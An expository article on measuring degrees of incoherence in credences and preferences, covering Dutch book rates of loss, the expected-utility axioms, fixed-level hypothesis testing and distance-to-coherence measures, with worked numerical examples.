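# Degrees of incoherence and approximate expected-utility representations

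## Coherence as a yes-or-no standard, and why degrees are wanted

In decision theory, an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms of expected-utility theory. Any violation makes an agent incoherent, and no real agent satisfies the axioms exactly. A degree of incoherence is a number that measures how far an agent falls short of them. An approximate expected-utility representation treats an incoherent agent as an expected-utility maximizer plus an error of limited size.

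Ann assigns probability 0.50 to rain tomorrow and 0.51 to no rain, while Bob assigns 0.9 to each. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1. Ann's sum to 1.01, which looks like a rounding error. Bob's sum to 1.8, which makes it hard to tell what he thinks about the weather. Both are incoherent under the classical theorems, which don't distinguish between them any further.

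### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A probability function gives no proposition a value below 0, gives every tautology (such as "it will rain or it won't") a value of 1, and gives "A or B" the sum of its values for A and for B whenever A and B cannot both be true. An agent's credences are coherent when at least one probability function agrees with all of them. The agent need not have a credence in every proposition, as long as the missing values could be filled in without breaking these rules.

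The usual test of coherence uses monetary bets. Suppose an agent has credence q in some proposition. A bet at the agent's own price costs qS and pays S if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false, where S is the stake. The agent therefore gains S − qS if the proposition is true and loses qS if it is false. Its expected gain, calculated with its own credence, is zero, so it should consider the bet fair and be as willing to sell it as to buy it. An opponent, called the gambler, picks the bets and the stakes.

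If the gambler sells Ann a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on no rain, she pays $1.01 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Bob pays $1.80 for the same two bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where each bet is fair by the agent's own credences but together they lose the agent money in every possible case. An agent whose two credences sum to less than 1 also faces a Dutch book, because the gambler can buy the bets from the agent instead of selling them.

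The theorem named after the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti is that a set of credences is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. The "only if" half matters as much as the "if" half, because obeying the axioms would have little point if coherent agents were open to Dutch books too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the "only if" half to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

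Ann is guaranteed to lose only if a gambler offers her the right bets and she accepts them. If the gambler reversed the bets by mistake, Ann would be guaranteed a profit of one cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more awkward case. If we read the axioms as giving every logical truth probability 1, an agent with credence 0.5 in a difficult theorem is incoherent, while one who makes a lucky guess of 1 with no evidence avoids that particular loss. Yet the cautious agent seems more reasonable. Anyone with finite computing power will be in the cautious agent's position fairly often.

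Some epistemologists have objected that if perfect coherence is out of reach, it is unclear why the axioms should matter to anyone. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal can still bind us, provided that it comes with a structure in which some imperfect agents are closer to the ideal than others. This reply fails without some way to rank one imperfect agent above another.

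Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, start from the same complaint, that de Finetti's criterion "merely partitions" agents' prices into two classes, when surely some are more incoherent than others. The size of the guaranteed loss can't measure the degree of incoherence by itself, because doubling every stake doubles the loss without changing the credences. A gambler takes a dollar from Ann at $100 stakes, for example, but only 80 cents from Bob at $1 stakes. So one has to divide the loss by some measure of how much the gambler bet, and there are several to choose from.

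### Preferences and the four axioms

For preferences the objects of study are lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities:

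EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If the utilities of $100, $200 and $300 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the lottery above has an expected utility of 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.51. Someone who maximizes expected utility ranks all lotteries by this quantity.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known axioms for such preferences in 1944. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), they are:

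- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, then L₁ is at least as good as L₃.
- Continuity. If L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in the agent's ranking, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between L₂ and a gamble that yields L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise.
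- Independence. L₁ is at least as good as L₂ exactly when a mixture of L₁ with any third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of L₂ with that same lottery in the same proportion.

Independence is the axiom that makes a gamble's utility the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. People often violate it in experiments, most famously in the choice problems that the French economist Maurice Allais devised.

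A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a given list of axioms ranks options as if by a particular formula. Here the formula is expected utility. If the four axioms hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers L₁ to L₂ exactly when EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂). The axioms are also necessary for such a function to exist. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can be changed by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The mathematics is not in doubt. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the result in the proof assistant Lean 4, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) published another formalization in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

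The probabilities in these lotteries are given and need not be anyone's opinion. Leonard Savage's 1954 version doesn't assume given probabilities. The agent chooses among acts whose consequences depend on how the world turns out, and if the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's longer list of axioms, we can derive both a utility function and a unique probability function from them. Credences and preferences are therefore more closely connected than they seem, although most work on degrees of incoherence treats them separately.

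### What happens when an axiom fails slightly

Suppose an agent violates the independence axiom only slightly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies only that no expected-utility function represents its preferences exactly, which is also true of an agent whose preferences have no pattern at all. Some expected-utility function may get nearly all of the first agent's preferences right, but we cannot learn this from the theorem.

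The proof starts with a best outcome and a worst outcome. By continuity, for every outcome x there is a gamble between these two that the agent finds exactly as good as x. The utility u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. The proof then takes any lottery and replaces its outcomes, one after another, with their equivalent gambles. By independence, the agent finds the lottery equally good after each replacement. At the end only the best and worst outcomes are left, and the overall chance of the best one is the lottery's expected utility.

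Every step relies on an exact indifference. If each replacement can shift the agent's valuation by 0.01, then after ten replacements the total could be off by 0.1, or the errors might cancel. Finding out requires a different theorem, one that assumes an axiom holds up to some error ε and bounds how far the agent is from expected utility. Chambers and Echenique (2026) prove several such theorems in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. The phrase "almost implies near" comes from Robert Anderson, who in 1986 studied the general situation in which an object that almost has a mathematical property must lie near one that has it fully.

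### What can be incoherent, and how to grade it

Credences, preferences and observed choices can all be incoherent, but observed choices need separate treatment because an experimenter sees only a finite list of them, while a preference relation covers infinitely many lotteries. The list may fit expected utility perfectly even though the subject's preferences are incoherent, if the experiment left out the choices that would have revealed this. It may also fail to fit because a subject with coherent preferences pressed the wrong button.

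Researchers grade these failures in three main ways. One is to measure the guaranteed loss described above relative to the size of the bets. This measure suits credences best, because they set the prices of the bets.

Another measure of incoherence is the distance to the nearest coherent state. Ann would become coherent by lowering each of her credences by 0.005, while Bob would have to lower each of his by 0.4. For preferences, the corresponding measure is the gap between a utility function that describes the agent's preferences and the closest function of the expected-utility form.

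A natural way to grade observed choices is by the smallest error that explains them. Suppose a shopper picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. Unless the shopper is indifferent among all three, no utility function makes each choice the best available. If any one choice is dropped, however, the other two fit. One could also measure the error by how badly the shopper must have misjudged the fruit. Chambers and Echenique trace the basic ideas to papers by Sydney Afriat, Hal Varian, and Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks, published between 1973 and 1990. They think this applied literature relies on the intuition that large measured errors make data hard to reconcile with the theory, and does not formally link the size of a violation to how close the chooser is to a rational agent.

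With only two credences, guaranteed loss and distance give the same ranking, and by either measure Bob is 80 times worse than Ann. With more credences, different measures can give different rankings. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent gives every ticket a 0.002 chance. Each credence is only 0.001 higher than it would be for a fair raffle, so by the largest single change needed, this agent is more coherent than Ann. But the credences sum to 2, so a gambler can sell the agent a bet on every ticket that pays $1 if the ticket wins, collect $2 in total and pay out $1. The changes needed add up to 1, which is worse than Bob's 0.8. Whether this agent is nearly coherent depends on which measure matters, and that probably differs between someone betting on a single ticket and someone insuring the whole raffle.

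### What a good measure must do

A measure of incoherence should be zero if and only if the agent is coherent. A tiny change to a credence should also make only a tiny difference to the measure. A yes-or-no verdict, scored 0 for coherent and 1 for incoherent, meets the first condition but not the second, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as Ann's total moves off 1.

These two demands are incompatible with a third that seems just as mild. The third is that a credence should not affect the score if it belongs to no minimal conflict, meaning an incoherent set of credences that becomes coherent if any one member is dropped. De Bona and Finger (2014) prove in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that no measure can satisfy all three demands.

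In their counterexample, an agent gives credence 0.5 + ε to "rain with wind", 0.5 to "rain without wind" and 0.8 to "rain", where ε is a small positive number. The first two credences conflict because they sum to more than 1. The 0.8 is compatible with either of them taken singly, so the first two form the only minimal conflict, and by the rule the 0.8 should not affect the score. As ε shrinks to zero, the score of this pair must fall to zero, because the pair is coherent at ε = 0, and by the rule the score of all three credences must fall with it. But at ε = 0 the three are still incoherent, since 0.5 and 0.5 make 1 and the agent gives rain only 0.8. Their score there has to be positive, so it must jump. De Bona and Finger keep the first two conditions and weaken the rule. That seems the right choice, because the 0.8 does conflict with the other two credences jointly, and the definition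 of a minimal conflict leaves this out.

The last requirement, that the number mean something, is harder to make precise. A loss of one cent per dollar staked has an obvious meaning, at least for agents who bet, but a distance of 0.005 needs a further account of why an agent should mind being that far from coherence. Utilities raise another problem because their scale is arbitrary. Dividing every utility by a thousand shrinks the gap between two functions a thousandfold while the preferences stay the same. Chambers and Echenique deal with this in their theorem on lotteries by setting the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, so that a gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the whole range.

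### From small violations to behaviour

One question in the work on approximate coherence is whether a small violation of the axioms implies that a coherent agent is nearby. For Ann, it clearly does. For the raffle agent, the answer depends on how distance is measured. For preferences over lotteries, establishing the implication requires a theorem whose assumptions may not hold.

The other question is whether an agent that is close to a coherent one also behaves like it. Suppose u describes an agent's actual preferences, v is an expected-utility function, and the two differ by at most δ on every option. Then the option with the highest v has a u-value at most 2δ below the maximum, because v can overrate that option by up to δ and underrate the agent's best option by up to δ. So if δ is small, an adviser who uses v will never recommend an option that is much worse for the agent than the best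 one.

A function v can closely approximate an agent's values and still give the wrong prediction about what the agent will choose. Suppose the agent values tea at 0.70 and coffee at 0.71, while v assigns 0.705 to tea and 0.70 to coffee. The two functions differ by at most 0.01, but the agent always chooses coffee, while a prediction based on v would be tea.

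## Measuring incoherence by the loss a gambler can guarantee

We can measure the degree of incoherence by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, and the result depends on how we measure size. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats each bet as an investment by both the agent and the gambler, which gives two ways of dividing. A 2002 paper by Schervish and colleagues adds a third, and two ways of combining several bets, which makes six measures altogether.

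### The formula

Suppose the agent has credences q₁, …, qₙ in the propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, and the gambler picks the stakes S₁, …, Sₙ. If a stake is positive the agent buys the bet, and if it is negative the agent sells it. The agent's gain from bet i is

Yᵢ = Sᵢ(Iᵢ − qᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if Aᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The total gain Y is the sum of these. It varies with how the world turns out, and the guaranteed loss is what the agent loses in the case that suits it best:

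G(Y) = max{0, −(the largest value of Y in any possible case)}

If the agent at least breaks even in some case, G(Y) is zero and there is no Dutch book. The rate of loss for this set of bets is

H(Y) = G(Y) / f(e(Y₁), …, e(Yₙ))

where e(Yᵢ) is the size of bet i and f combines the sizes into one number. The agent's rate of incoherence is the largest H(Y) that the gambler can reach by choosing the stakes.

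There are three candidates for e, the size of a single bet:

- The agent's escrow is the most the agent could lose on the bet. An agent that buys a $1 bet at a credence of 0.6 could lose 60 cents, and one that sells it could lose 40.
- The gambler's escrow is the most the gambler could lose, so these two amounts change places.
- The absolute stake is $1 in both cases. Schervish and colleagues call this the neutral choice.

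An escrow is the deposit that a cautious opponent would demand before betting. For credences between 0 and 1, the agent's escrow and the gambler's escrow add up to the stake, so dividing the guaranteed loss by either escrow gives a higher rate than dividing it by the stake. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, call the rate based on the agent's escrow the agent's rate of loss and the rate based on the gambler's escrow the gambler's rate of profit.

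### Combining several bets

It might seem simpler to add all the bets together and measure the size of the result. But a $1 bet on rain plus a $1 bet on no rain is just a fixed payment of 1 − q₁ − q₂ to the agent, and that number already tells us whether the credences are coherent. Schervish and colleagues want the divisor to measure only how much the gambler bet, so they let it depend only on the sizes of the separate bets. They put seven conditions on the combining function f:

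1. Multiplying every size by the same number multiplies the total by that number. Otherwise the gambler could change the rate by scaling the bets.
2. The order of the bets makes no difference, because it is only the order in which someone wrote them down.
3. Enlarging a bet never reduces the total, since bigger bets should need a bigger divisor.
4. A bet of size zero adds nothing. It needs no money behind it.
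5. The total is never more than the sum of the sizes. Several bets together shouldn't require a larger deposit than the same bets made separately.
6. Small changes in the sizes make only small changes in the total.
7. The total for a single bet is its own size, which is what e was supposed to measure.

Condition 5 makes the sum the largest possible total. The smallest possible total is the size of the largest single bet. If every other bet shrinks to zero, condition 3 prevents the total from rising, and conditions 2, 4 and 7 make it equal to the size of the remaining bet. Every permitted f therefore lies between the maximum bet size and the sum. A larger divisor gives a lower rate, so the sum gives the lowest rates and the maximum gives the highest.

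### A worked example

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in an event and 0.6 in its negation. A gambler sells the agent a bet on the event at stake S₁ and a bet on its negation at stake S₂. The agent gains 0.4S₁ − 0.6S₂ if the event happens and 0.4S₂ − 0.6S₁ if it doesn't. If the larger stake is less than 1.5 times the smaller, the agent is therefore guaranteed to lose at least 0.6 times the smaller stake minus 0.4 times the larger.

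For neutral/sum, we divide the guaranteed loss by S₁ + S₂. If r is the smaller stake's share of this total, the rate is 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r) = r − 0.4. Since r can't exceed one half, the gambler does best with equal stakes, and the rate of incoherence is 0.1. With $1 stakes, the agent pays $1.20, collects $1 and loses 20 cents on bets totalling $2.

Equal stakes are best for the other divisors too. Neutral/max divides the 20 cents by the largest stake, $1, which gives 0.2. The agent could lose 60 cents on each bet, so the agent's escrow/sum rate is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. The gambler could lose 40 cents on each, so the gambler's escrow/sum rate is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

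The same calculation works for Ann, Bob and the agent that gives each of 1,000 raffle tickets a 0.002 chance:

| Divisor | Ann (0.50 and 0.51) | 0.6 and 0.6 | Bob (0.9 and 0.9) | Raffle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral/sum | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Neutral/max | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agent's escrow/sum | 0.0099 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Gambler's escrow/sum | 0.0101 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.001 |

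All four measures rate Ann as more coherent than Bob, but his incoherence is 80 times hers by the neutral measures, 45 times by the agent's escrow and nearly 400 times by the gambler's. The raffle agent is either more coherent than Ann or less coherent than Bob, depending on the measure. It pays $2 for the full set of tickets and loses $1, half of what it paid. To win that dollar, the gambler has to write $1,000 worth of bets, and could lose $0.998 on each of them considered separately. These separate losses add up to $998, but covering the bets would not require a deposit that large, because only one ticket can win.

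### Choosing which bets to make

The gambler doesn't always use every credence. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and the agent's credences are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Selling the agent a $1 bet on each event earns a sure 50 cents against a gambler's escrow of $1.50, a rate of profit of 1/3. Schervish and colleagues show that the gambler does better to leave out the third event. The first two bets alone earn a sure 30 cents against an escrow of 70 cents, a rate of 3/7. The third bet would add 20 cents to the profit but 80 cents to the escrow, which lowers the rate. Leaving out a bet like this never helps when the profit is divided by the agent's escrow instead, because the third bet then adds 20 cents to both the profit and the escrow.

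The same paper considers how an agent that is already incoherent should price something new. Suppose its credences in the three events are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A gambler can buy $1 bets on all three for 80 cents and collect $1, a rate of profit of 1/4. Now the agent must price a ticket that pays nothing, $10 or $20 if the first, second or third event happens, respectively. Weighting the payouts by the credences gives $7, but the credences sum to only 0.8. If the missing 0.2 all belonged to the $20 outcome, the ticket would be worth $11. The theorem implies that any price from $7 to $11 leaves the gambler's rate of profit at 1/4.

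At a price of $6, however, the gambler can buy the ticket for $6, a $20 bet on the first event for $6, and a $10 bet on the second for $3. Together these cost $15 and pay $20 whatever happens, so the rate of profit rises to 1/3. For a coherent agent, the range of safe prices shrinks to a single price, the expected value.

When the credences sum to less than 1, this agent can also calculate conditional credences by the ordinary formula without increasing its incoherence. Its credence in the second event, given that the first does not happen, would be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. So an agent that cannot fix its existing credences still has a reason to apply the usual rules to them.

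### Where the escrow rates misbehave

Suppose a voucher is certain to be worth $10 and an agent will pay $10.01 for it. The agent is certain to lose a cent, which is also the most it could lose, so its agent's-escrow rate is 1. If it will pay $20, it loses $10 out of an escrow of $10, and the rate is still 1. The rate is 1 however large the overpayment is, and drops to 0 when the price falls to $10. The gambler's escrow works even less well here, because the gambler cannot lose anything, so the divisor is zero and the rate is infinite.

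The neutral rate is simply the price minus the true value, so it shrinks smoothly as the agent corrects its price. Schervish and colleagues show that neutral/sum is always continuous in this sense. The escrow rates are continuous only if every price is coherent on its own, with some room to spare. This matters for logical truths, which are constants too: a credence of 0.999 in a tautology gets the same agent's-escrow rate as a credence of 0.5. (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, nevertheless propose rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.)

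Another test compares two agents that take the same bets. If the second agent always loses more than the first, it should have the higher rate. The neutral rates always pass this test. The agent's-escrow rate can fail if one of the bets is a sure win for the agent, and the gambler's-escrow rate can fail if one is a sure win for the gambler.

The neutral choice has its own problem, because it depends on units. Buying one contract that pays $100 is the same as buying a hundred contracts that pay $1 each, yet the first counts as a stake of 1 and the second as a stake of 100. This doesn't trouble Schervish and colleagues, who see no compelling reason to link the two, since an incoherent agent might not price the large contract at a hundred times the small one. They also admit they have found no practical interpretation of the neutral divisor comparable to a deposit. For credences, the unit problem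 disappears if every bet pays $1 per unit of stake, so I think neutral is the better choice there.

### Fixed-level significance tests

Many scientists reject a hypothesis whenever the data would be surprising enough if the hypothesis were true, and they use the same threshold, usually 5%, in every experiment. Statisticians have long known that this habit conflicts with maximizing expected utility. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) wanted to measure how serious the conflict is, so that they could distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

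In their example, a statistician must decide whether the mean of a normal distribution is 0 (the null hypothesis) or 1 (the alternative) from one measurement with a known standard deviation. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The level of a test is its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. The statistician always picks the level 0.05 test that is least likely to miss a true alternative.

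If the standard deviation is 1, this test rejects the null hypothesis when the measurement exceeds 1.645. A measurement of exactly 1.645 is 3.14 times as likely if the mean is 1 as if it is 0. Someone minimizing expected errors would be undecided at that point only if the null hypothesis had started out 3.14 times as probable as the alternative, a prior probability of 0.7586. If the standard deviation is 2, the cutoff rises to 3.29 and the likelihood ratio there is 2.01. The implied prior falls to 0.6676, so the statistician is acting as if the null hypothesis became less probable when the instrument got noisier.

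A preference between two tests can be treated as a bet on the null hypothesis. At standard deviation 1, preferring a level 0.05 test to a level 0.10 test means accepting a 0.13 higher chance of missing a true alternative in return for a 0.05 lower chance of a false rejection. This is sensible only if the null hypothesis has probability at least 0.7217. At standard deviation 2, preferring level 0.05 to level 0.01 is sensible only if that probability is at most 0.6975. In effect, a statistician with both preferences buys a $1 bet on the null hypothesis for 72.17 cents and sells it for 69.75, losing 2.42 cents. Dividing this loss by the sum of the two escrows, $1.0242, gives an escrow/sum rate of 0.0236.

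A gambler who chooses better alternative tests can push the two prices towards the implied priors. The loss is then 0.7586 − 0.6676 = 0.091, and dividing by 1.091 gives a maximum rate of 0.0834. This is half the rate of the agent who assigns 0.6 to both an event and its negation, and about eight times Ann's.

Some fixed-level tests cannot be exploited this way. Schervish and colleagues show that no combination of such trades makes a Dutch book when the alternative is that the mean is anything other than 0 and the statistician uses the standard two-sided test. A mean of 0 and a mean very close to 0 produce almost the same data, but rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong in the first case and right in the second, so a trade that loses in one case must gain in the other.

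They also look at minimax estimation, which chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. For estimating a proportion from one observation and from four, they find trades with a neutral/sum rate of 0.0011. We can't conclude from this that minimax estimation is 76 times more coherent than fixed-level testing, because the divisors differ and these bets pay out differences in squared error, which are small to begin with. With one observation, the minimax estimator's expected squared error is only 1/16.

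### Whether a statistician who does not bet should care

Experimenters tend to answer Dutch book arguments by pointing out that they don't bet. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, thinks this is a fair answer to the result as it stands. To guarantee that the experimenter loses, the gambler has to multiply each trade by a suitable number, about 5.6 and 7.6 in the example above. Malinsky asks what these multipliers could mean in a laboratory. Nobody can run a test 5.6 times, and repeating a test on the same data would achieve nothing.

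One could rescale the multipliers and read them as the chances of running each test, with a coin toss deciding which. But statisticians disagree about whether such a coin toss should affect how they evaluate a test, so the argument would then convince only those who already take one side. Malinsky concludes that the Dutch book gives a non-Bayesian no compelling reason to change methods.

Malinsky finds such a reason in the same mathematics. Classical statisticians already agree that they should prefer one test to another if its expected loss is lower under some hypothesis and no higher under any. He extends this principle to the total expected loss over several experiments. Fixed-level testing violates the extended principle, and the violation involves neither bets nor prior probabilities.

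For example, if the statistician uses level 0.05 for both of the measurements above, the chances of a false rejection add up to 0.10 and the chances of missing a true alternative add up to 1.614. If the statistician instead uses level 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and level 0.02 when it is 2, the first sum stays at 0.10 and the second falls to 1.597. The improvement is small, fewer than two errors per hundred pairs of experiments, and it occurs only when the alternative is true.

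A statistician could refuse to add up losses across unrelated experiments. That seems hard to defend for anyone who runs many experiments and cares about their total number of mistakes, so Malinsky's argument is more persuasive than the Dutch book. He applies it to particle physics, where journals generally accept a claim to have observed a new particle only at a significance level of about 3 in 10 million, regardless of the sample size.

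His practical advice, which draws on work by the statisticians Scott Berry and Kert Viele, is to lower the level as the sample grows. This is right for large samples, but it fails in the example above, where both measurements are so noisy that the better pair of tests has the higher level for the more precise measurement.

### Swamping

The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that neutral/sum measures only an agent's worst fault. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology. If the gambler buys a $1 bet on the tautology for 90 cents, the agent loses 10 cents on a stake of $1, a rate of 0.1. If the gambler sells the agent $1 bets on p and not-p, the agent also loses 10 cents, but on stakes of $2, a rate of 0.05. With all three bets, the agent loses 20 cents on stakes of $3, a rate of 0.067. So the gambler bets only on the tautology, and the rate of incoherence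 is 0.1.

The agent's rate stays at 0.1 whether it now repairs its credences in p and not-p or makes them worse by raising its credence in not-p to 0.6. Staffel calls this the swamping problem, in which the rate reflects only the worst fault. It arises because combining two Dutch books adds their losses and their stakes, so the combined ratio of loss to stakes always lies between the original two. An agent with 0.6 on an event and 0.6 on its negation has a neutral/sum rate of 0.1, and it would have the same rate if it made the same mistake about ten unrelated events.

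Neutral/max avoids this because it divides the loss by the largest single stake. Once the gambler has made one $1 bet, further $1 bets don't increase the divisor, so the gambler makes every bet that adds to the loss. In the example, the agent loses 20 cents and the largest stake is $1, so the rate is 0.2. Making the agent coherent on p and not-p lowers the rate to 0.1, while raising not-p to 0.6 increases it to 0.3. Ten unrelated 0.6-and-0.6 mistakes give a rate of 2, ten times the rate for one.

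The sum is exact when the faults concern logically unrelated propositions, because the agent's best case for one set of bets can then occur together with its best case for the other. De Bona and Finger consider the stronger demand that the scores of two groups of credences add up whenever no minimal conflict includes credences from both. Their impossibility proof rules out this demand too, and neutral/max doesn't meet it. In their rain-and-wind example, the credences of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 together have a rate of ε, and the credence of 0.8 in rain has a rate of zero on its own, but all three together have a rate of 0.2 + ε. De Bona and Finger also show that Dutch book measures of this general kind correspond to distance-based measures computable by linear programming.

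Neutral/max is the better measure of how incoherent an agent is overall, and of whether a correction has reduced that incoherence. It also fits a betting market that limits the size of each bet but not the number of bets. However, it tends to grow with the number of opinions. An agent with Ann's one-cent error on each of a hundred unrelated questions has a rate of 1, higher than Bob's 0.8. Neutral/sum is more useful for finding an agent's weakest point, or for a gambler who has a fixed total to stake and wants the best return on it.

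A low rate of either kind shows only that the agent is hard to exploit. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. His neutral/sum rate is 0.3. He can reduce it to zero by moving both credences to 0.5 or by raising only his credence in tails, to 0.8, but only the second change makes his credences match what he knows about the coin.

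## Measuring incoherence by distance to the nearest coherent probabilities

Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He can become coherent by moving to any pair of credences between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. To say how far he is from coherence, we need to choose a way to measure the distance from his credences to these coherent pairs. Two of the simplest distances equal two of the betting measures.

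### The shape of the coherent credences

We can treat an agent's credences as the coordinates of a point. For credences in rain and no rain, the point lies in a square, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis, each from 0 to 1. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the truth values are also points in the square, at the corner (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent credences form the straight line between these two corners. Ann, at (0.50, 0.51), is just above the line, while Bob, at (0.9, 0.9), is near the top right corner.

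The same construction works for any number of propositions. A probability function gives each possible case a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. Coherent credences are therefore a weighted average of the truth-value points. Conversely, any weighted average of those points is coherent, because its weights define a probability function. The set of all weighted averages of some points is called their convex hull. On a flat surface, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

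The shape of the hull depends on how the propositions are logically related. "Rain" and "rain with wind" have three possible cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the coherent credences fill a triangle in which rain is at least as probable as rain with wind. If two propositions are logically unrelated, all four corners are possible, so the hull is the whole square and any pair of credences in it is coherent. With three propositions, the credences are points in a cube. For "rain with wind", "rain without wind" and "rain", the only possible corners are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so the hull is a triangle inside the cube where the third credence is the sum of the first two.

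### Choosing a distance

Suppose the agent's credences are q₁, …, qₙ and x₁, …, xₙ are coherent. Three common ways of measuring the distance between them are:

- the largest single change, which is the largest of the |qᵢ − xᵢ|
- the sum of changes, |q₁ − x₁| + … + |qₙ − xₙ|
- the squared distance, (q₁ − x₁)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²

Making an agent's credences coherent may require changing several of them. The distance to coherence is the smallest that the largest of these changes can be. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example of an agent with credence 1/2 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation. These credences sum to 5/6, but coherent ones would sum to 1. The largest change is smallest when both credences rise by 1/12, to 7/12 and 5/12, so the distance is 1/12.

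The sum of changes is 1/6 however the correction is split between the two credences. For Joshua, it is 0.6 whether he moves to 0.5 and 0.5 or keeps his credence in heads and raises tails to 0.8. The other two distances are smallest for 0.5 and 0.5, which is the worse correction given what he knows about the coin. The squared distance always has a single nearest point, but that point need not be the one best supported by the evidence.

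The squared distance belongs to a larger family, the Bregman divergences. Take a smooth function φ whose graph is bowl-shaped (strictly convex) and draw the tangent to it at q. The graph lies above the tangent everywhere else, and its height above the tangent at x is the divergence:

d(x, q) = φ(x) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(x − q)

If φ(x) = x², the Bregman divergence d(x, q) is (x − q)². If φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q)). Swapping x and q usually changes the result, so a Bregman divergence is only distance-like. For several credences, we add up the divergences. The Bregman distance to coherence is the smallest total divergence d(x, q) over all coherent x.

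These divergences come from scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the truth value. If the probability of rain is x, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of x(1 − x) + (x − q)². The first term doesn't depend on q, so the second term, the divergence, is the expected extra penalty for reporting q instead of x. Every strictly proper scoring rule of the usual additive kind generates a divergence in this way. This is why moving to a nearest coherent point can improve accuracy, as *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) discusses in detail.

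The distances for the agents in the betting examples are:

| Distance to coherence | Ann (0.50 and 0.51) | 0.6 and 0.6 | Bob (0.9 and 0.9) | Raffle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Sum of changes | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0001 | 0.041 | 1.02 | 0.307 |

The raffle agent ranks between Ann and the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 by squared distance, but between that agent and Bob by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rankings differ because Kullback–Leibler divergence is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, and the raffle agent's credences are all twice what they would be for a fair raffle. An agent that is certain of both a proposition and its negation is infinitely far from coherence by this divergence, but 0.5 away by the largest change in any credence.

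Zynda's own ranking of agents is based on which parts of their credences are coherent when taken separately, not on numerical distance. Ann and Bob rank equally, since each is coherent about rain alone and about no rain alone, but not about both together. The comparison is more informative for the raffle agent, who is coherent about any 500 tickets but not about any 501. Zynda conceded in a footnote that someone whose credences were all very close to a probability function could still do badly by this standard. He thought both senses of comparative coherence were worth developing. Numerical closeness is more useful for deciding whether an agent is nearly coherent.

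### Why the guaranteed loss equals the distance

The values in the first two rows of the table match the neutral/sum and neutral/max rates of incoherence, and these two pairs of measures always agree. If the absolute stakes sum to 1, the largest loss a gambler can guarantee equals the largest-change distance. If each stake can instead be anything up to 1, the largest guaranteed loss equals the sum-of-changes distance.

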